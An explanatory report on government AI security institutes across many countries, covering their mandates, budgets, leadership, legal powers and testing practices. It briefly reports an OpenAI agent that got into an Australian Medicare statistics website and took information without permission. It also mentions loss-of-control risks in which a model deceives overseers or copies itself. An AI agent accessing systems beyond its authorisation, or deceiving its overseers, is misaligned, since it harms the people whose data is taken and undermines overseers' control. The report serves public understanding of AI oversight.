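# Government AI security institutes: mandates, choice of risks and use of evidence in regulation

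## What a government AI security institute is

An AI security institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks for a government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in autumn 2023, and more than ten governments now have one or something close to it. Many were first called "AI safety institutes", including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which changed its name in February 2025. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

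Staff at government AI security institutes try to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards against this work. They often do this before the model is released to the public. Most of the institutes cannot order a company to act on their findings.

### Features of the type

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was an early attempt to define an AI safety institute. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and identified what they shared. All three were part of government, centred on technical expertise, and had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not for AI policy at large. None had regulatory powers. Testing was central to their plans and informed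 their research, their work on standards and their cooperation with other countries.

Being part of government can give an institute access to sensitive knowledge and influence over companies. The UK government's founding document for AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. A university biologist can ask a chatbot about pathogens, but cannot compare its answers with what scientists at a defence laboratory know about weapons. Araujo and colleagues add that a company that refuses a government's request has reason to worry that a law will follow.

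The institutes' hiring reflected their technical emphasis. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other so that humans can judge their claims. The reasoning for the narrow mandate was that health or employment agencies can handle AI in their own fields, but someone has to keep up with the most advanced models, which change much faster than most things governments deal with.

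Three institutes are few to base a definition on, and Japan's fits it only loosely. It had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and it planned to use tests that other institutes had built. Only Britain had by then published much about actual evaluations. So the "first wave" consisted of the British design and two other governments' plans to follow it in their own ways. The description is still useful because later institutes can be compared with it.

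### Regulators, standards bodies and research funders

The UK's AISI was founded without the power to block a model's release, unlike a medicines regulator, which can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied. The government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its tests would never designate a system as "safe". Under those terms, a developer could release a model even after an alarming test result.

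The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, is the main exception. It has a safety unit, treats evaluation as a core activity and sits with the national institutes at international meetings. But it also enforces binding law, so CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think-tank survey of these bodies, distinguishes it from the national institutes.

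An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization produce agreed rules and methods through long consultation. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means working out good practice and drafting guidelines, from setting one, which means turning those guidelines into official and often enforceable rules. Institutes mostly develop standards. Britain left setting AI standards to a separate AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads.

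The American AI security institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, while Britain's started out closer to a laboratory. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the announcement that created the American institute, put standards for safety, security and testing first among its tasks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read this as an order to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into concrete tests. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, CSIS expected the institute to produce technical guidance that could support rulemaking across federal agencies.

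A government AI security institute employs researchers who run experiments themselves, sometimes on models that nobody outside the developer has seen, and who must report the results to a government. A research funder, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has an AI safety programme, pays other people to do the research. An institute may also give grants, as AISI has. Singapore is a borderline case. Its government designated an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute in May 2024, and five months later Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's work had changed to match.

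### Basic concepts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model can stop being a frontier model without becoming any less dangerous. The declaration also covers some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm, which might include a model built only to design proteins.

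An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets. AISI's founding document listed four subjects for early evaluations: abilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers; effects on society, such as manipulation and discrimination; the strength of a system's protections; and loss of control, where a model deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission.

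People in the field disagree about what should follow from an evaluation's result. In 2023, the UK government did not treat evaluations as pass/fail tests or as conditions for release, and it set up AISI to provide information about AI systems. A year later, Araujo and colleagues described evaluations as tests that should lead to predefined actions depending on the outcome, in the way that a failed inspection keeps a car off the road. Much of the debate about these institutes is over whether anyone should attach consequences to the results and, if so, who.

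Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers filter questions and answers, suspend suspicious accounts, and train models to refuse. Testers want to know both what the model could do with the safeguards off and how much effort it takes to get past them.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still make changes. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can repair a safeguard or withdraw the model after release. Once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, and nobody can recall the copies. Open weights do make testing easier in one way, because testers need no one's permission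 after release.

The terms "safety" and "security" cause the most confusion. Safety covers any serious harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, while security covers harm that involves an adversary or concerns the state's duty to protect its people. If a benefits office uses a model that quietly disadvantages some applicants, that is a safety problem, but it involves no adversary. If a fraud gang uses the same model, that is a security problem as well as a safety problem.

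Governments have not used the term "AI security" consistently. In AISI's founding document, it meant only protecting AI systems against attack or theft. By the time the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in 2025, the term had expanded to include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". That may well have been true of its staff's daily work, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list of subjects, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

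The institute still covered loss of control after it changed its name, although this risk can arise without a human adversary. Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves and that the country must not ignore them.

### How the institutes began

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different purpose. (A foundation model is one trained on very large amounts of data for use in many tasks.) The British government put £100 million into the taskforce in April 2023 and modelled it on the one that had bought Covid vaccines. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would go to infrastructure and public service procurement, and presented safety mainly as a way to help people trust and adopt the technology.

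By September the emphasis had shifted to testing models. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers to do the tests. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that in June the responsible department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, employed one frontier AI researcher. It also argued for public testing because, without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

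The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee). Under the founding document of 2 November, the institute took over the taskforce's research and evaluation, while the department kept the work on using AI in public services and building national capability.

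That date was the second day of the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Ten countries and the EU, without China, also met leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing. According to the UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. Governments would act under their own laws and "depending on their circumstances", and no company took on a legal duty to hand over a model.

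The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute the same week, while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was at the summit. It tied the institute to duties that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department days earlier. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024.

The idea then spread through the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It commended "public and/or government-backed institutions" that support safety research, testing or guidance. This description is much looser than the think tank's and covers both a European law enforcer and a Singaporean research centre. The signatories wanted a reliable body of evidence "to inform policy efforts", and said they aimed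 to link their institutes in an international network. Canada and South Korea launched institutes in November 2024, France in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

### From mandate to decision

Several things have to go right for an institute to inform policy. Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in six weeks, and its home country has an institute like Britain's.

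The institute starts from its mandate, the tasks and powers that a law, order or ministerial decision gives it. In this example, a minister has asked it to study serious risks to national security and public safety, but it has no power to demand access to the model. It has enough staff to examine only a few of dozens of possible dangers, so it chooses biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under a voluntary agreement, the company gives the institute access to the model for three weeks, including a version with the safeguards off.

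The staff then test the model, giving it tools, careful prompts and plenty of computing time to bring out its full ability. This is called elicitation. Suppose they find that the model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that after two days of trying they can get the same help with the safeguards on. They report both findings to the company and the minister.

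Other people decide how to respond to the institute's finding, and no response is automatic. The company might delay the release, add a filter or go ahead as planned. The minister might pressure the company, warn allied governments or ask Parliament for a new law.

An earlier failure would have left them with nothing to decide, or with the wrong impression. If the company had lent only the version with safeguards on, the staff might have been unable to tell whether the model could not help or was refusing to. If the staff had made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, they would have reported less ability than it had, and everyone would have felt reassured. If the minister had asked only for work on cyberattacks, nobody would have looked at the biology.

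If the company had offered the same model in the European Union, the test might have been much the same. But access would not have depended on the company's goodwill alone, because the EU AI Office can require documents and run evaluations under the AI Act. The office would also have received the result, and it can seek changes and impose fines.

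## Mandates, money and reporting lines in Britain and the United States

Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a law creating its AI security institute. British ministers set up AISI, and the US Department of Commerce set up what is now CAISI. Later governments in both countries have renamed their institute, changed its work and moved it closer to the head of government, all without a legislative vote.

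### AISI's mandate

In AISI's founding document of November 2023, the UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It listed three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

The government wanted the research to produce tools for governing AI as well as knowledge. It suggested, for example, that AISI might develop methods for checking whether a company had complied with a country's AI rules. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell each other, and in 2023 the companies had no clear channel for sharing information with the government. Through its information-sharing function, AISI could act as a trusted go-between, but only for information that companies chose to give it.

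AISI would have no say over regulations or releases. Within those limits, the government described the three functions as the ones AISI would perform "initially", and let it adjust its activities as long as they served the mission.

AISI's founding document was a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without asking for a vote. No Act of Parliament established AISI or defines its tasks. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Spending Review*, in Civil Service World, described it as a DSIT directorate, meaning it was part of the department rather than a separate public body.

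AISI has no statutory basis, so it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or document or answer questions. Ministers can also redirect it with an announcement. In February 2025 they narrowed its work to risks with security implications and informed the UK Parliament in a written statement. No law fixes the director's term, requires the institute to publish its evaluations or prevents a minister from withholding a report.

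*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The newspaper's reporter watched AISI staff get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, and it is reasonable to keep that method private. But outsiders can't easily tell whether security is always the reason for withholding research.

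The arrangement did let the government set up the institute quickly. It opened a week after Sunak announced it, with the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers, chair and advisory board already in place. Legislation would have taken much longer and required ministers to define the tasks of a body whose subject was changing every few months.

### AISI's money, staff and computing

The founding document came with a promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed that much public money. A later government could have dropped the promise, but so far none has. The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead, included £240 million for the institute.

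In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. It did not specify the period AISI's money would cover. Spread over three years, the extra money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent, and by less over a longer period.

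The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 staff, but the institute advertised for a director to help lead about 200. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only technical staff, since the institute's website lists more than 100 of them, with policy, operations and strategy teams listed separately.

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. This is high for the British civil service, but The New York Times reports that many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to several hundred billion.

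AISI also has priority access to the AI Research Resource, the government's pool of computing power for researchers, and to the government's programme for building larger supercomputers. Together these are worth more than £1.5 billion, but AISI shares the machines with other users, so the figure does not count towards its budget. Priority access matters because testers who run out of computing time may stop before they have found what a model can do.

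### AISI's leaders and the move to the Cabinet Office

Several of AISI's leaders have also worked for the prime minister. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, came from the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI, a post that included responsibility for AISI, according to the UK government's biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as AISI's interim director, Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

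The leadership changed again in the summer of 2026. UKTN, in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would become director. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser when the government created the institute. Nate Burnikell, who had led AISI's research and evaluation teams, became chief strategy officer. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung was giving up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and would stay on as Vice-Chair.

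These connections probably help AISI, because a prime minister is more likely to act on a warning from someone who used to work in the same building. They also carry a risk, because a director who came from a job advising the government, and may return to one, has little to gain from publishing results that embarrass it.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost immediately. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's page on the main government website also places it there. A government press release two days after the fact sheet, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed AISI more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that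 combines 10 Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, AISI's own website still placed the institute in DSIT, which no longer existed.

AISI now shares an office with the AI Taskforce, another new unit, which runs the government's AI strategy and works to get public services to use AI. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Its staff report to the head of the civil service and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ilott as the official in charge. The press release did not set out a reporting line for AISI, but its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November.

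Under this arrangement, AISI works beside colleagues whose job is to spread the technology it tests, which is an obvious worry. DSIT was already promoting AI when it housed AISI, and the same secretary of state was responsible for both. But the people promoting AI now have direct access to the prime minister.

The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, pointed out that the reorganisation also moved cyber policy to the culture department, separating it from AI security work for the first time. AISI spends much of its time testing how well models can break into computer networks, so the minister who most needs some of its results is now in a different department.

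### Three names for the American institute

The American institute has been part of NIST since November 2023, but its name has changed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department directed it to work on standards, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind many of these duties, but the institute continued to operate.

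In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* described the centre as the government's main point of contact for the AI industry. In a presentation the following March, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus. Two were about security: helping people deploy American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The list did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, which the centre also did.

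The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* says the agency is adopting the term "as directed". NIST uses it for everything it used to call AI, including ordinary language models and machine learning for scientific research, so the new name does not mean that the centre has turned to studying machines more intelligent than humans.

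The latest renaming changed the centre's tasks very little beyond replacing "AI" with "SI". In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency lists six:

- writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards
- making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
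- assessing the abilities of American and rival countries' systems, and who is adopting the foreign ones
- looking for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
- coordinating tests with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services
- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

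The last of these tasks has no counterpart in AISI's founding document, and it can conflict with the second. If the centre found that an American model gave real help to someone building a weapon, European regulators could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules, and the centre would then have to argue against those rules. The task list does not rank the two duties.

The centre has kept up one part of its original work, drafting guidance, under all three of its names, even though it stopped publishing its assessments of models during 2026. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. The guidance is voluntary, like everything else the centre asks of companies.

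### Money and leadership in Washington

Congress gave the centre "up to $10 million" for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording sets no minimum. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the sum at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. At AISI's top ordinary salary, $10 million would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Most of the companies whose models the centre tests are American, so the United States has more to test than Britain but a much smaller testing budget.

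The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months. Since then Arvind Raman has been acting director while also heading NIST, whose other work ranges from quantum science to manufacturing. The effects on the centre's work are hard to measure from outside, but companies deciding how much to share with it have dealt with three people in charge in one year.

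The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but two news reports from late 2026 suggest that the White House now directs at least some of its work. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a story by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time the centre lost the first director, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both to help manage it. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

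On 8 November ABC News reported that, according to two anonymous former officials, staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories differ on whether officials would move or only answer to someone new, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. But one story relied on current officials and the other on former ones, and they agree enough to conclude fairly safely that the White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. It is much less clear what the White House has done with that influence.

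Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen. The centre has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing frontier models before release, and its findings are more likely to affect a release if someone in the White House reads them, but that person is also well placed to ask for a milder version.

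### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with support from both parties. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032.

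An authorisation is permission to spend. Congress has to provide the money separately, so the centre might not get $20 million even if the bill passed. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later, without endangering the bill.

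To become law, the bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. If it has not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. In November the centre was still using the name that followed from Trump's executive order, not the one in the bill. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger draft law that would give the centre a legal basis and override many state AI laws. Hardly anyone on the committee objected to the centre, but overriding state laws is much more controversial, so combining the two could delay both.

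### How secure the two institutes are

A statute would protect the American centre more than it would protect AISI. A president who wanted to close a centre established by law would have to persuade both chambers of Congress to repeal the law, or defy them, whereas a British prime minister with a solid majority can usually get a law repealed. The larger benefit for AISI would be the powers over companies and the duty to publish that a statute could include.

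For now, either government could close its institute without legislation. Burnham dissolved an entire department in the first days of the new government, and AISI was only one of its directorates. The commerce secretary could presumably fold the American centre back into the rest of NIST, though doing so would annoy members of both parties in Congress, which has set aside money for the centre by name.

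AISI's funding partly protects it in a way that its legal position does not. Its budget is set several years ahead, so it can hire people who would not leave a company for a one-year post. Closing it would also embarrass ministers, who have just promised it another £120 million. The American centre depends on a small sum that Congress decides each year.

NIST should in principle give the American centre more distance from politicians than AISI has, because it is a measurement agency with a long reputation for technical work and two layers of officials separate the centre's staff from the president. AISI has no such separation, and its closeness to the prime minister is official policy. But the British arrangement is public, so a member of Parliament who suspects that someone has suppressed a result knows which minister to question. If the American centre's staff answer informally to the White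 House, a congressional committee that questions the commerce secretary may be asking the wrong person.

The American centre's recent history suggests that an institute is less likely to be abolished than to weaken gradually as it loses directors, runs short of money and takes on tasks that compete with testing. So far, AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, and the American centre has survived a president who revoked the order behind its original duties.

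## Mandates in other jurisdictions and how they compare

Most other governments also created their institutes by announcement, and few have given them more power over companies than AISI has. The main exceptions are the European Union, whose testers work for a regulator, and South Korea, whose parliament has written its institute into law. Elsewhere, governments have given the work to a public agency, a university or a ministry, or divided it among existing bodies.

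### The European Union's regulator

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it in its directorate for digital policy. The office's authority comes from the AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted later that year. Under the Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Officials can require a developer to hand over documents and give them access to a model, including its source code. They can evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts to do it. The Act made these powers enforceable from August 2026.

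The legal powers to supervise general-purpose AI models belong to the European Commission, not to its AI Office. The Commission could merge the office into another department, but it would still have to supervise those models until the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. If a British or American minister closed their country's institute, nobody would have a legal duty to do its work.

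The office also draws up codes of practice, works on standards and promotes the use of AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (about September 2024), the office started with €46.5 million that the Commission took from existing budgets. The think tank worried about how slowly the office was hiring. More than 104 days after its launch, it had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, whereas the American institute had hired Paul Christiano within 74 days. The think tank suggested that the Commission might do better to focus on enforcement and leave research on risks to a new scientific body, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

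That comparison was made early, and it was a little unfair to an office that was also preparing to enforce a large new law. By 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff across all its work. But the think tank had a point, because the right to examine a model is of little use without staff who know how to do it.

### South Korea's institute in law

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 12 of the act gives the institute a basis in statute, which AISI and CAISI lack. The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, study safety policy, develop evaluation criteria and methods, research safety technology and standards,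 and cooperate with other countries.

Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require the minister to do so, and it gives the institute no right to demand anything from a company. The Act puts safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and the ministry enforces them. The institute can help the ministry judge whether a developer has done enough, but the ministry deals with any developer that refuses to cooperate.

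### Japan's institute and the AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that also runs the national examinations for IT engineers and publishes computer security advice. The institute has mainly produced guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Centre for Future Generations could not establish the institute's budget at the time.

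A company can apply these guides to its own product without giving anyone else access to a model. This is useful in a country where many businesses build on foreign models, but the government learns little from it about what the newest of those models can do.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which mainly aims to promote AI. The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of all the ministers and chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for developing and using AI. The government is also to investigate cases where someone's use of AI has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no penalties for those that do not, and it does not require anyone to test a model before release.

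The Act gave the whole cabinet a formal role in AI policy, so the institute now has a more obvious audience, but it did not make the institute a regulator. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal guidance. A domestic company that wants to stay on good terms with them will probably cooperate, but a foreign developer has less reason to.

### Singapore's university centre

In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre opened in 2022 with a S$50 million grant, and the government's media and communications authority oversees it. Its researchers work on testing, designing safer models, and ways to show where content came from and whether AI made it. The Centre for Future Generations credited Singapore with already having red-teamed a frontier model in 2024, when the EU AI Office had nothing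 comparable to show.

Reusing an existing centre saved time, and academics usually want to publish their findings, but a university is poorly suited to handling classified information about weapons. The centre has no power over developers. The government made it an AI safety institute by designation, and could presumably designate another body instead.

### Groups of existing bodies in France, India and China

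France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. Inria and LNE had already started a joint AI evaluation centre in 2024. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

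INESIA can draw on people who already test software and measuring equipment professionally, but each of them has another employer with other priorities. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, though France, as an EU member, benefits from the AI Office's power to do so.

India announced its institute the same month, as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. The electronics and IT ministry is the hub, and universities and other research organisations are the spokes, each taking on projects such as detecting deepfakes or reducing bias. This structure spreads money and expertise around a large country, and is better suited to running a research programme than to building a team that can test a new model in three weeks. The institute has no power to demand access.

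China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of universities and state-linked laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and much of its work has been to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It also has some standing with Chinese companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that in July 2025 CnAISDA convened the meeting at which Chinese AI companies updated their voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed the first version seven months earlier. Five new companies signed the second, which asked signatories to assess how people might misuse their systems in "frontier fields".

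Another Chinese body besides CnAISDA has a claim to the role. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international comparison of how countries manage AI risks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a Chinese model reaches the public, and neither organisation has that power. Since August 2023, developers whose public-facing models could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. This gives the Chinese state more control over releases than Britain, the United States or Japan has.

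Most of China's assessment has little to do with the dangers that AISI studies. Developers have to show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reliable. A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk, mostly of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, and they recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. Chinese officials do recognise those risks, and a non-binding, government-backed framework covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

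### What Germany has

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but was not a founding member of the International Network, the group of national institutes formed that November. The Centre for Future Generations left Germany out of its survey because the government had announced no substantial plans for an institute. The country's public expertise is spread across different bodies. The Federal Office for Information Security publishes advice on attacks against AI systems. The German Aerospace Center runs an Institute for AI Safety and Security, which works mainly on making AI dependable in things like vehicles and aircraft, not on testing frontier models for the government. For supervision of general-purpose models, Germany relies on the EU AI Office.

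### Canada and Australia

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. Some of the money goes to independent academic research through CIFAR, a research organisation, and some to projects that the government chooses and the National Research Council carries out. The institute has no power over companies. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

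Australia's institute is the newest in this comparison, and internal government documents show its founders' intentions unusually clearly. Two ministers announced it on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), promising that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

The department that was building it had something more modest in mind. In briefings it later released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials told ministers in February that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. It would be a branch of the department with four teams:

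- one to track new abilities, risks and harms
- one to test advanced AI systems
- one to advise government agencies and regulators, and to deal with the intelligence services
- one to handle requests from regulators and to track what they did about the risks

The last team is unusual. AISI's founding document has no equivalent, and most institutes have no way to ensure that anyone acts on a warning. An Australian minister could in principle ask the team which regulators had acted, although the team has no power over those that had not.

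The department received A$29.8 million for the institute over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the Australian news agency AAP, put the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year, about 16 times Australia's average. When a senator complained about the difference, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute would get stronger over time and that it sat inside a department much as the British and Canadian institutes do. Canada's and Singapore's institutes have funding closer to Australia's. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, pointed out that all these sums are tiny compared with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

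### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, two months after the department expected the institute to start work, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI did not tell the government until September. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

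The Australian government had begun to change its approach before it knew about the breach. In a speech on 15 July, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced new national standards for AI and an Office of AI in his department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). The breach made it much easier to argue that the standards should be compulsory.

Two inquiries then reached similar conclusions. A parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report on safety. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company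 would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

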